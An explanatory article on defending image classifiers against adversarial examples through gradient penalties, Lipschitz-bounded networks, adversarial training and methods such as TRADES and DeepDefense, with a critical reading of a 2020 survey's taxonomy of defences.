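# Defending against adversarial examples by smoothing gradients and lowering the Lipschitz constant

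## Why a small change in the input can flip a model's answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an altered photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the model gives it a different label, often with high confidence. One family of defences trains the model so that its output changes slowly when its input changes. Some penalise steep derivatives with respect to the input during training. Others limit the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Nearly all the evidence on these defences comes from image classification with perturbations of limited size.

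*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, traces research on adversarial examples to two independent groups. Battista Biggio, a co-author of the tutorial, and his colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks by perturbing the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

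### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image's pixel values, and computes one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the answer is right when the margin is positive. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

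Training changes the model's weights, θ, to reduce the loss. It uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker usually cannot change the weights, so they hold them fixed and use the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, can compute both gradients. The difference between them is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The derivative of that score with respect to the weight wᵢ is the pixel value xᵢ, and its derivative with respect to the pixel xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. Ordinary training ends near a point where the average weight gradient is close to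 zero, but it does not require the scores at that point to be flat with respect to the pixels.

Computing the input gradient requires access to the model. Xu and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. However, Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. A black-box attacker can therefore build a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and try them on the target.

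### How large is a small change?

Without a limit on the perturbation, the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the maximum size of the perturbation under a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the pixel changes in combination, and the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels or spread them over many.

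*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These norms only approximate what a person would notice. For example, a small rotation that hardly anyone would remark on can be a very large change in either norm. The paper names better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research.

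### A linear example

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, as many as there are pixels in a 100 by 100 grey image. Some of its weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01, and an attacker may change each input by up to 0.03.

An attacker can raise the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight and decreasing every input with a negative weight. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 to the score, and 10,000 such changes add 3. If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each change, with the size kept the same, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. A sum of n random signs has a typical size of √n, so the score typically changes by √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03.

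The worst case is thus 100 times the typical case. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, and it comes entirely from the choice of signs. A model can give the right answer under random noise of a given size and still fail under a chosen perturbation that changes no pixel by more than the noise did.

How large a change of 3 is depends on how much the score normally varies. If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1, because it is the sum of 10,000 terms that each have a variance of 0.0001. The attack therefore moves each input by 3% of its standard deviation and the score by three times its own.

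Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument in general form. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can move the score by εmn, so they concluded that vulnerability can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the rate. Engineers usually initialise a network with weights that shrink as 1/√n, which keeps the signal at a constant strength from layer to layer. The worst-case change in the score then grows only as √n. In the example, 40,000 inputs would have weights of 0.005, and the worst-case change would be 6 instead of 12. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for most common architectures at the start of training. In their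 experiments, it persisted after training and faded with stronger regularisation.

Tests on real classifiers match the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the signs of the weights. They also tested whether training on random noise would protect a small neural network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with a random ±0.25 added to each pixel left the error at 86.2%, and noise drawn evenly from between -0.25 and 0.25 left it at 90.4%. Training on adversarial perturbations lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so a model trained on it learns little about that direction.

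The worst-case change in the example's score is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weight vector (the sum of the absolute values of the weights), or 0.03 × 100 = 3. For an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ1 norm is replaced by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 1 here. Both are examples of a dual norm. The dual norm of a vector z is the largest value that y·z can reach when y has size at most 1 in the attacker's norm. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. A value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is known, because an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 would change the score in this example by at most 0.03, and the attacker would need an ℓ2 budget of 3 to match the effect of an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

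Over a short enough distance, a neural network's loss is almost linear in its input. The input gradient then takes the place of the weight vector, and the loss can increase by at most about ε times the gradient's dual norm. Researchers disagree about how far this approximation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network is made of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an adversarial image seems to lie many pieces away from the original. This contradicts the strict version of the linear account, which assumes a single linear region around each input, but it leaves open how much the slope changes between pieces. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the first-order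 term dominated the rest. Mądry and colleagues found that the link between harmful perturbations and the gradient's direction weakened as perturbations grew, and some harmful perturbations even pointed against the gradient. The linear approximation is probably a good guide for small perturbation budgets and an unreliable one for large budgets.

### Lipschitz constants

The gradient describes a single point. An attacker can move anywhere within the budget, so a defender would like a statement about the whole neighbourhood, and the Lipschitz constant supplies one. It is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

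‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

Here f stands for the scores, not the final label. The label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so the labels of any classifier that ever changes its answer would violate the condition, as Brau and colleagues note. The global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, including pairs that don't resemble any real photograph. The local constant applies the same inequality only within a small region around one input. It can be much smaller than the global constant and is more relevant to the safety of that input.

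For a smooth function with a single output, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region. In the linear example the gradient is the same everywhere, so the constant is 100 for perturbations measured in ℓ∞ and 1 for those measured in ℓ2. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends the equality to functions with several outputs and with kinks, including ReLU classifiers. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs, replaces the gradient, and at a kink one considers the Jacobians of the neighbouring pieces and mixtures of them. Because the constant depends on the largest gradient in the region, a small gradient measured at the photograph can mislead, as the slope may be steeper a short distance away.

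The largest slope of a ReLU network, its Lipschitz constant, is hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can even approximate it to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. They also built a method that computes it exactly, but the running time can grow exponentially, and they did not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. Defenders of such models therefore use either the gradient at the training examples, which can miss steep places, or an upper bound on the constant, which can be far above its true value.

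In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest the year before. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11. Each layer can amplify what the previous one passes on, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network. Eight layers at the lowest value would give about 3,300. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because the true constant may be far lower. They suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training loss.

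### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples drawn from some source of data. Nobody in that procedure plays the part of an attacker, and Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, argue that vulnerable models should therefore come as no surprise. The remedy from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that plans for the worst case within stated limits, is to change the objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues popularised in 2017, the task is to choose the weights θ that minimise

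E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is now the loss, y the correct label, δ the perturbation and E the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: to find the perturbation within the budget that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the defender's, and it runs over the weights. If the defender could bring this value close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model.

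Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so researchers use attacks that approximate the solution. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the input gradient once and moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This is the attack from the linear example with the input gradient in place of the weights, and it is exact for a linear model. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the result back inside the budget if the step left it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point within the budget.

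Adversarial training runs such an attack on each batch of examples, using the current weights, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The justification is Danskin's theorem: under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst-case input. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

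In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean test images from 95.2% to 87.3% for the same architecture. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks had a budget of 8, so the ten-point gap reflects only the strength of the attack. The choice of attack also matters during training. With large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples adapted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

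The chief weakness of adversarial training as evidence of robustness is that an attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss within the budget, and a better attack may find a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. This is encouraging, but it covers only attackers who follow gradients, and they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. Gradient penalties instead approximate the inner maximum to first order and directly penalise the resulting term, ε times the dual norm of the input gradient.

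### Two meanings of raising the bar

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) describes one group of defences as changing the behaviour of the gradient, "making it harder for attackers to achieve their objective". An attack can become harder because it needs a larger perturbation, or because finding a perturbation no larger than before takes more skill. Mądry and colleagues treat the two as one aim when they describe earlier work as trying to train a model with no adversarial examples, or at least one whose adversarial examples an adversary "cannot find" easily.

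The size of the smallest perturbation that changes a right answer into a wrong one is a property of the model and does not depend on the attack. Xu and colleagues define robustness at a given input as this size. In the linear example, suppose the model answers "yes" when the score is positive, and an image has a score of 1.5. Each unit of ℓ∞ budget can lower the score by 100, so the smallest change that brings it to zero is 0.015 per pixel. If the model had the same score but half the ℓ1 norm, the attacker would need 0.03. A lower gradient makes a model more stable only if the margin, which here is the score, does not shrink in proportion. Halving every weight halves the gradient but also lowers the score to 0.75, so 0.015 per pixel still flips the answer.

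Hiding a model's gradient does not remove its adversarial examples. In a thought experiment, OpenAI considers an image classifier that reports only its most likely class. A tiny change to a picture of an airplane leaves the output at "airplane", so the gradient is zero and an attacker who relies on it has no direction to follow. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The same is true of the linear model if it reports only "yes" or "no". Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the change of 0.015 per pixel works just as well. The cleverhans blog post *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) describes how an attacker can get around the missing gradient by training a smooth substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting examples on the original.

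A defence makes the model itself more stable only if an attacker then needs a larger perturbation to change the answer. A defence can also make the gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist nearby, which researchers call gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) identifies gradient masking as among the most common reasons why a defence appears effective and later breaks. It is especially easy to mistake for stability in defences that shrink the input gradient, because a model can meet a penalty on the gradient at the training images by being flat across the whole perturbation budget or only at those images.

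## The families of defence in Silva and Najafirad's survey

In their 2020 survey, Silva and Najafirad sort defences against adversarial examples into three families. Gradient masking leaves the attacker without useful gradients. Robust optimisation changes the training objective, or the model, so that perturbing the input does not change the classifier's prediction. Detection methods are meant to identify adversarial inputs before the classifier acts on them. The survey concentrates on robust optimisation, which it divides into adversarial training, regularisation and certified defences. Most methods that smooth gradients or lower the Lipschitz constant fall under regularisation.

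Silva and Najafirad took the scheme from a 2019 review by Xu and colleagues, which has the same three families and the same three classes of robust optimisation, and they credit it as the basis of their diagram. Xu and colleagues write that robust optimisation can aim either to minimise the worst loss from perturbations up to a fixed size or to maximise the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Silva and Najafirad base their account on the first aim alone, although at least one method they cover, DeepDefense, pursues the second.

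### Three treatments of the inner maximum

Nobody can compute the inner maximum of the min-max problem exactly for a large network, so each class of robust optimisation uses a substitute.

Adversarial training uses the loss at the perturbation an attack has found, which is only a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified defences mostly use a provable upper bound instead. Suppose the worst loss on some image is 1.0, an attack finds 0.7, and a proof gives an upper bound of 2.5. Training that reduces the loss found by the attack to 0.1 may leave the worst loss at 1.0, whereas reducing the upper bound to 0.1 guarantees that the worst loss is at most 0.1. The drawback is that a loose upper bound can stay high even when the model is stable, in which case it can't be used to prove that stability.

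Regularisation adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on some quantity that tends to be large in fragile models. Only some penalties make the sum an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient is a first-order estimate, and the true worst-case loss may be higher or lower. Penalising the layers' Lipschitz constants is better justified, because Xu and colleagues give an inequality in which the average worst-case loss is at most the average ordinary loss plus a term proportional to the product of those constants. Parseval networks are based on this inequality, so they have about as much in common with certified defences as with gradient penalties.

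### What the regularisation class contains

Silva and Najafirad discuss eight methods under regularisation. Only three penalise a derivative directly, and three others run an attack during training, as adversarial training does.

| Method | What the penalty or constraint acts on | Penalises a derivative? | Attack during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive networks | Each layer's derivatives | Yes | No |
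| Jacobian-based margins | The Jacobian near the training images | Yes | No |
| Input-gradient penalty | The gradient of the loss | Yes | No |
| Parseval networks | Each layer's weight matrix | Indirectly | No |
| DeepDefense | The size of the perturbation an attack needs | Only through the attack's steps | Yes |
| TRADES | The change in the prediction under attack | No | Yes |
| Metric learning | Distances between internal representations | No | Yes |
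| Robust transfer | Drift away from a robust model's features | No | Only for the original model |

Gu and Rigazio, who proposed contractive networks in 2014, found that attackers could still fool them but needed considerably more distortion. Sokolić and colleagues' work on Jacobian-based margins began with the question of how well a network's accuracy carries over from training images to new ones. Their bound on the loss of accuracy depends on the margin and on the Jacobian's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a small ℓ2 perturbation. They turned the bound into a penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared input gradient, hoping to make the model's decisions easier to interpret and harder to attack.

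Metric learning adjusts a network's internal representation of an image, which is the list of numbers that a late layer computes. Mao and colleagues observed that a PGD attack places this representation among those of a wrong class. Their penalty pulls the representations of images in the same class together, whether or not the images are perturbed, and pushes those of different classes apart. Robust transfer adapts a network that has already had adversarial training to new classes. Shafahi and colleagues found that the network stayed robust when they retrained only the final layer and the normalisation layers, but its robustness dropped sharply when they retrained more. To preserve that robustness, their penalty keeps the adapted network's features close to the original's.

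### DeepDefense: lengthening the attacker's path

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, penalised images that are easy to attack. They measured ease of attack with DeepFool, which approximates the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. In a two-class model with a single score f, each DeepFool step treats the score as linear and moves the input just far enough to bring it to zero. The length of the step is

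|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂.

In the linear example of the previous section, the score is 1.5 and the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so the distance is 1.5. Halving every weight would lower a penalty on the gradient alone, but it would not change this distance, so the DeepDefense penalty would stay the same.

For each correctly classified image, the penalty is exp(−c·r), where r is the size of the DeepFool perturbation divided by the size of the image and c is a constant. The penalty is largest for images close to the boundary. Yan and colleagues rejected a linear penalty because a few very robust images dominated it and the vulnerable ones had too little influence. For misclassified images they reversed the sign, so that training brings the boundary closer and makes the error easier to correct. DeepFool computes its steps from the network's scores and derivatives, so training can differentiate through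 the whole attack and adjust the weights to lengthen the perturbation.

Yan and colleagues applied DeepDefense to networks already trained in the ordinary way. The average DeepFool perturbation rose from 11.1% to 22.5% of the image's size on a small MNIST network, and from 0.163% to 0.243% on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, tested on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly in both cases. The tests against PGD covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 21.3% to 45.1% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about a third of the budget Mądry and colleagues used, so these figures are little help in judging how DeepDefense would compare with their adversarial training.

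### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error, which is the share of inputs that some perturbation within the budget can turn into errors. Each of these inputs is either wrong before any perturbation or right but within ε of the decision boundary. The robust error is therefore the sum of the natural error and what Zhang and colleagues call the boundary error. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. It chooses the weights that minimise

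E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities and x′ is a perturbed version of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the probabilities can move within the budget, and a larger 1/λ gives that movement more weight. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The correct label y does not appear in it, so a defender can also apply it to images that nobody has labelled.

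A training step begins by copying each image and adding a little random noise to the copy. The noise is necessary because the second term is at its minimum, with a zero gradient, when the copy equals the original. PGD then changes the copy step by step to push its predicted probabilities away from the original's, moving it back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Zhang and colleagues used ten such steps on CIFAR-10. Finally, a weight update lowers the sum of the two terms.

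The procedure is close to adversarial training. The main difference is that the second term of TRADES compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the prediction on the clean image, rather than with the correct label. Zhang and colleagues classify TRADES as regularisation, and the term encourages a smooth output. But it measures the change across the whole perturbation budget, so a model that is flat only at the training image still incurs the penalty if the attack finds the steeper region nearby.

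The weight 1/λ matters because accuracy and stability can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every input lies within ε of a change of label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

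The conflict between clean and robust accuracy is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, where the task is easier, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. With a larger CIFAR-10 network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% against 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, compared with 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' own implementation of the input-gradient penalty scored 0% on the same test, so methods classed as regularisation can differ greatly in robustness. The proof behind TRADES covers only two classes, and the version for ten is a heuristic extension.

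### Why the survey's error rates cannot rank the methods

Silva and Najafirad collect results from ten papers on adversarial training and six on regularisation in one table. They acknowledge that the papers used different evaluation conditions, and they list the architecture, dataset, norm, attack and budget beside each error rate. These differ so much from row to row that the error rates can't be compared directly. Even the budgets are in different units. A budget of 8 in one row is the same as 8/255 in another, while the 33 for Parseval networks is a signal-to-noise ratio, where a larger number means a weaker perturbation.

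Two rows of the table concern a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but their error rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different attacks. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has an error rate of 54.2% under PGD, while TRADES has 18.76% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the same TRADES model at the same budget with other attacks, and its error rate was 38.6% under DeepFool and 43.4% under 20 steps of PGD. In their PGD test, the model of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 53.0%. The advantage of TRADES is therefore about ten percentage points, rather than the 35 in the table.

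The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two models. Of two TRADES models, the one with 1/λ set to 1 did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 84.0% robust accuracy compared with 81.2%, but worse under PGD, with 49.1% compared with 56.6%. Robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on the true figure, so the lower PGD results are the ones to trust here.

The DeepDefense row has a different problem. It lists a 50% error rate on ImageNet under FGSM, with ε equal to 0.00243. Yan and colleagues chose the FGSM budget for each network so that their own model would misclassify half the images, then tested the competing models at that budget. All six of their models therefore have a 50% error rate, on MNIST as well as on ImageNet. The undefended network is the useful comparison, and it misclassified 58.3% of the ImageNet images at the same budget. The 0.00243 is the average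 relative size of the DeepFool perturbation, not the FGSM budget.

The table has no row for any of the three methods that penalise a derivative directly, so it contains no evidence about them. For a reader interested in gradient penalties, this omission matters more than the errors.

### Where the sorting is unclear

Silva and Najafirad name a "Bayesian Approach" in the text as a fourth class of robust optimisation, but their diagram captions list only three. They define detection but do not survey detection methods, whereas Xu and colleagues review several kinds of detector and the attacks that defeated them.

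A single method can also belong to several classes. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz method combines a training penalty with a guaranteed radius around each input. Silva and Najafirad place it under certified defences, as Xu and colleagues do, while Yan and colleagues list it among regularisation methods. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between a model's outputs for a clean image and its perturbed version. The second term of TRADES is nearly the same, though it measures the difference in another way and uses another attack. Yet Silva and Najafirad put logit pairing under adversarial training and TRADES under regularisation.

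Gradient masking and regularisation are the hardest families to tell apart. Silva and Najafirad describe masked models as having loss functions that are "very smooth in the neighborhood of the input data". A successful gradient penalty also produces a smooth loss, and the training algorithm alone doesn't determine whether adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget. Gradient masking is better understood as a possible result of any defence than as a family of methods, and checking for it requires a strong attack or a proof.

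### Other ways to divide the field

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey by Machado, Silva (a different Silva) and Goldschmidt, separates proactive from reactive defences. A proactive defence tries to make the classifier classify adversarial images correctly. A reactive defence identifies such images before they reach the classifier, then discards or repairs them. This division is clearer than the one between masking and robust optimisation because it depends on what the defence does with the input rather than why it works.

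Machado and colleagues also sort defences by technique, into gradient masking, auxiliary detection models, statistical methods, preprocessing, ensembles and proximity measurements. They place adversarial training under gradient masking because it smooths gradients, yet they call the PGD version the most promising defence of its time. They put contractive networks under preprocessing and have no class for regularisation.

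Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the three families of Xu and colleagues and regrouped the defences by the cause of their robustness. One group, which includes metric learning, makes the representations of each class more compact and moves the classes further apart. The other, which includes adversarial training and Jacobian penalties, removes image features that a small perturbation can change, or teaches the network to ignore them. Smith expected a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only in the second group, but left most of the testing to future work.

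Defensive distillation, one of Smith's examples, shows a weakness in treating greater separation between classes as a defence. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The scores become 100 times larger, which Smith counts as greater separation. But the slope grows by the same factor, so the smallest perturbation that changes the answer stays the same, as it does when the weights are halved in the linear example.

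Brau and colleagues' table compares four strategies by whether they make a model more robust, whether they certify robustness, and whether they apply during training or at test time. Adversarial training makes the model more robust but certifies nothing. Formal verification can prove that a given prediction is stable, but it doesn't change the model. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, both improves and certifies robustness, although its certificates hold only with a stated probability. Lipschitz-bounded networks also do both, and their certificates are deterministic.

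These questions separate programs that check a finished network from methods that train a new one, which the 2020 survey groups together as certified defences. Brau and colleagues point out that either property can occur without the other. For a linear classifier, anyone can calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. Gradient penalties are not in the table. On these criteria they would resemble adversarial training, since they act during training and provide no certificate, though how much robustness they add has to be tested.

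### The survey's open problems, six years later

Silva and Najafirad blamed the race between attacks and defences on the fact that adversarial training only approximates the inner maximum. They went too far in concluding that there will always be an adversarial example near the input, because failing to prove an input safe does not show that an attack exists. But their underlying complaint still holds in 2026. Brau and colleagues report that adversarial training gives no guarantee, and that input transformations, denoising and detectors have repeatedly looked effective until someone tried a stronger or better-tuned attack.

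Silva and Najafirad were also concerned about the Shadow Attack, which makes large but natural-looking changes to an image so that it is misclassified and nearby images get the same wrong label. A certified defence then issues a certificate for the wrong answer. Silva and Najafirad say that this breaks certified defences, but the mathematics still holds. As Brau and colleagues explain, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The attack does show that users can be badly misled if they treat a certificate as a sign of correctness.

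The largest change since the survey is in how much computation a guarantee takes. In 2020, Silva and Najafirad considered certification almost impractical for larger datasets, because the available methods had to handle the nonlinear constraints of every layer and made poor use of parallel hardware. Complete verification of ReLU networks is still intractable in general, but if a network is built from layers with known Lipschitz constants, its answer can now be certified from the scores of the same forward pass that produced it. The survey listed Parseval networks, an early attempt to control those constants, as one of eight regularisers, whereas Brau and colleagues treat Lipschitz-bounded networks as a separate family.

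Silva and Najafirad also objected that the certified radii were too small and that the norms matched human vision poorly. They said most models could be certified only up to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.3, while people barely notice a perturbation of 4 and can still recognise images after one of 100. Certificates that take less computation do not fix the mismatch with human vision, because a Lipschitz certificate still measures the perturbation in a chosen norm.

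## How a robustness penalty differs from ordinary regularisation

Engineers used regularisation long before anyone had described an adversarial example. In its ordinary sense, the word covers changes to training whose purpose is better accuracy on new, unaltered data. The usual problem is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Silva and Najafirad extend the word to defences that keep a small change in the input from altering the model's decision. Yet the one formula they give when they introduce this class is the ordinary kind:

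L(x + δ, y) + λ‖θ‖₂,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They describe the second term as a sum of squared weights, so the norm should be squared, which makes it the standard penalty known as weight decay. It contains no derivative with respect to the input. The perturbation δ appears only in the loss, so the formula describes adversarial training with weight decay added, and the weight-decay term would be the same if there were no attacker.

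### Weight size and input sensitivity

A network with two weights shows the difference. Let f(x) = v·ReLU(u·x), where x and both weights are positive. The output is uvx, so the slope is uv, while weight decay penalises u² + v².

| Weights (u, v) | Squared norm, u² + v² | Slope, uv |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 1 |
| (1.4, 0.2) | 2 | 0.28 |

A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). Any attack therefore works equally well on both, but the squared norm, which weight decay penalises, is 50 times larger for (10, 0.1). The weights (1.4, 0.2) have the same squared norm as (1, 1), but a given change in the input moves the output only 28% as far. Weight size and input sensitivity can therefore vary independently over a wide range. A penalty on the slope depends only on the function the network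 computes, whereas weight decay also depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network uses.

Small weights do limit the slope, because uv is never more than half of u² + v². But the limit can be far above the actual slope. For u = 10 and v = 0.1, the limit is about 50 and the slope is 1. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) gives a similar argument for larger ReLU networks, in which the total size of the weights limits the size of the Jacobian. In the paper's experiments with weight decay, a stronger gradient penalty shrank the Jacobian but produced larger weights, until the penalty was so strong that accuracy collapsed. Without weight decay, a stronger gradient penalty produced smaller weights.

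For a linear model, penalising the sum of the squared derivatives of the scores is the same as penalising the sum of the squared weights, because the Jacobian of the scores is the weight matrix. Penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is different, because that gradient also depends on how wrong the model is. It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer, even if the weights are large.

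The penalties do different jobs, so a designer can use both. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, combined cross-entropy with weight decay and a penalty on squared input gradients, and gave each penalty its own coefficient. The gradient penalty applied only to the parts of the input that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Ross wanted to stop models from reaching right answers for the wrong reasons, such as a background that happens to appear with one class in the training data. If the annotator marks the whole input, the gradient penalty becomes a general penalty on input sensitivity.

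### Derivative penalties before adversarial examples

Researchers first penalised input derivatives to improve ordinary accuracy. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, judged a training algorithm by how well it generalises from training data to test data. Their algorithm, double backpropagation, adds a Jacobian-based term to the usual loss so that small changes in the input have little effect on the output. The idea is plausible for handwriting, since a new 7 often differs only slightly from a 7 in the training set. Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the derivatives by hand, and slow hardware restricted them to networks with two hidden layers. According to Varga and colleagues, several groups later reinvented the method without knowing of the original.

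Another route to the same penalty is to add random noise to the training inputs. The noise blurs each example, which makes it harder for the network to fit individual points exactly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to the loss. Suppose that a network has output f(x) and target t, and that the noise in each input is independent, with an average of zero and a small variance η². Bishop expanded the output around the clean input and averaged the squared error over the noise. The terms proportional to the noise cancel, because positive and negative values are equally weighted, but the squared terms remain. The result is approximately

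E [ (f(x) − t)² ] + η² · E [ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ].

The expansion also produces a term with second derivatives, multiplied by the remaining error f(x) − t. Bishop showed that this term can be dropped when finding the best network. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is close to the average target, so the remaining errors cancel. Training with a little noise therefore has the same solution as training on clean inputs with a penalty on squared input derivatives. For a linear model the formula is exact, and the penalty is weight decay, equal to η² times the sum of the squared weights.

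In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) used a derivative penalty to learn features from unlabelled images. An autoencoder has an encoder, which converts an image into a list of features, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. The penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. On its own, it would make the features constant, but the decoder could not then reconstruct the image. Training with both the penalty and the reconstruction objective therefore keeps the features sensitive to the ways in which training images differ and makes them insensitive to most other changes.

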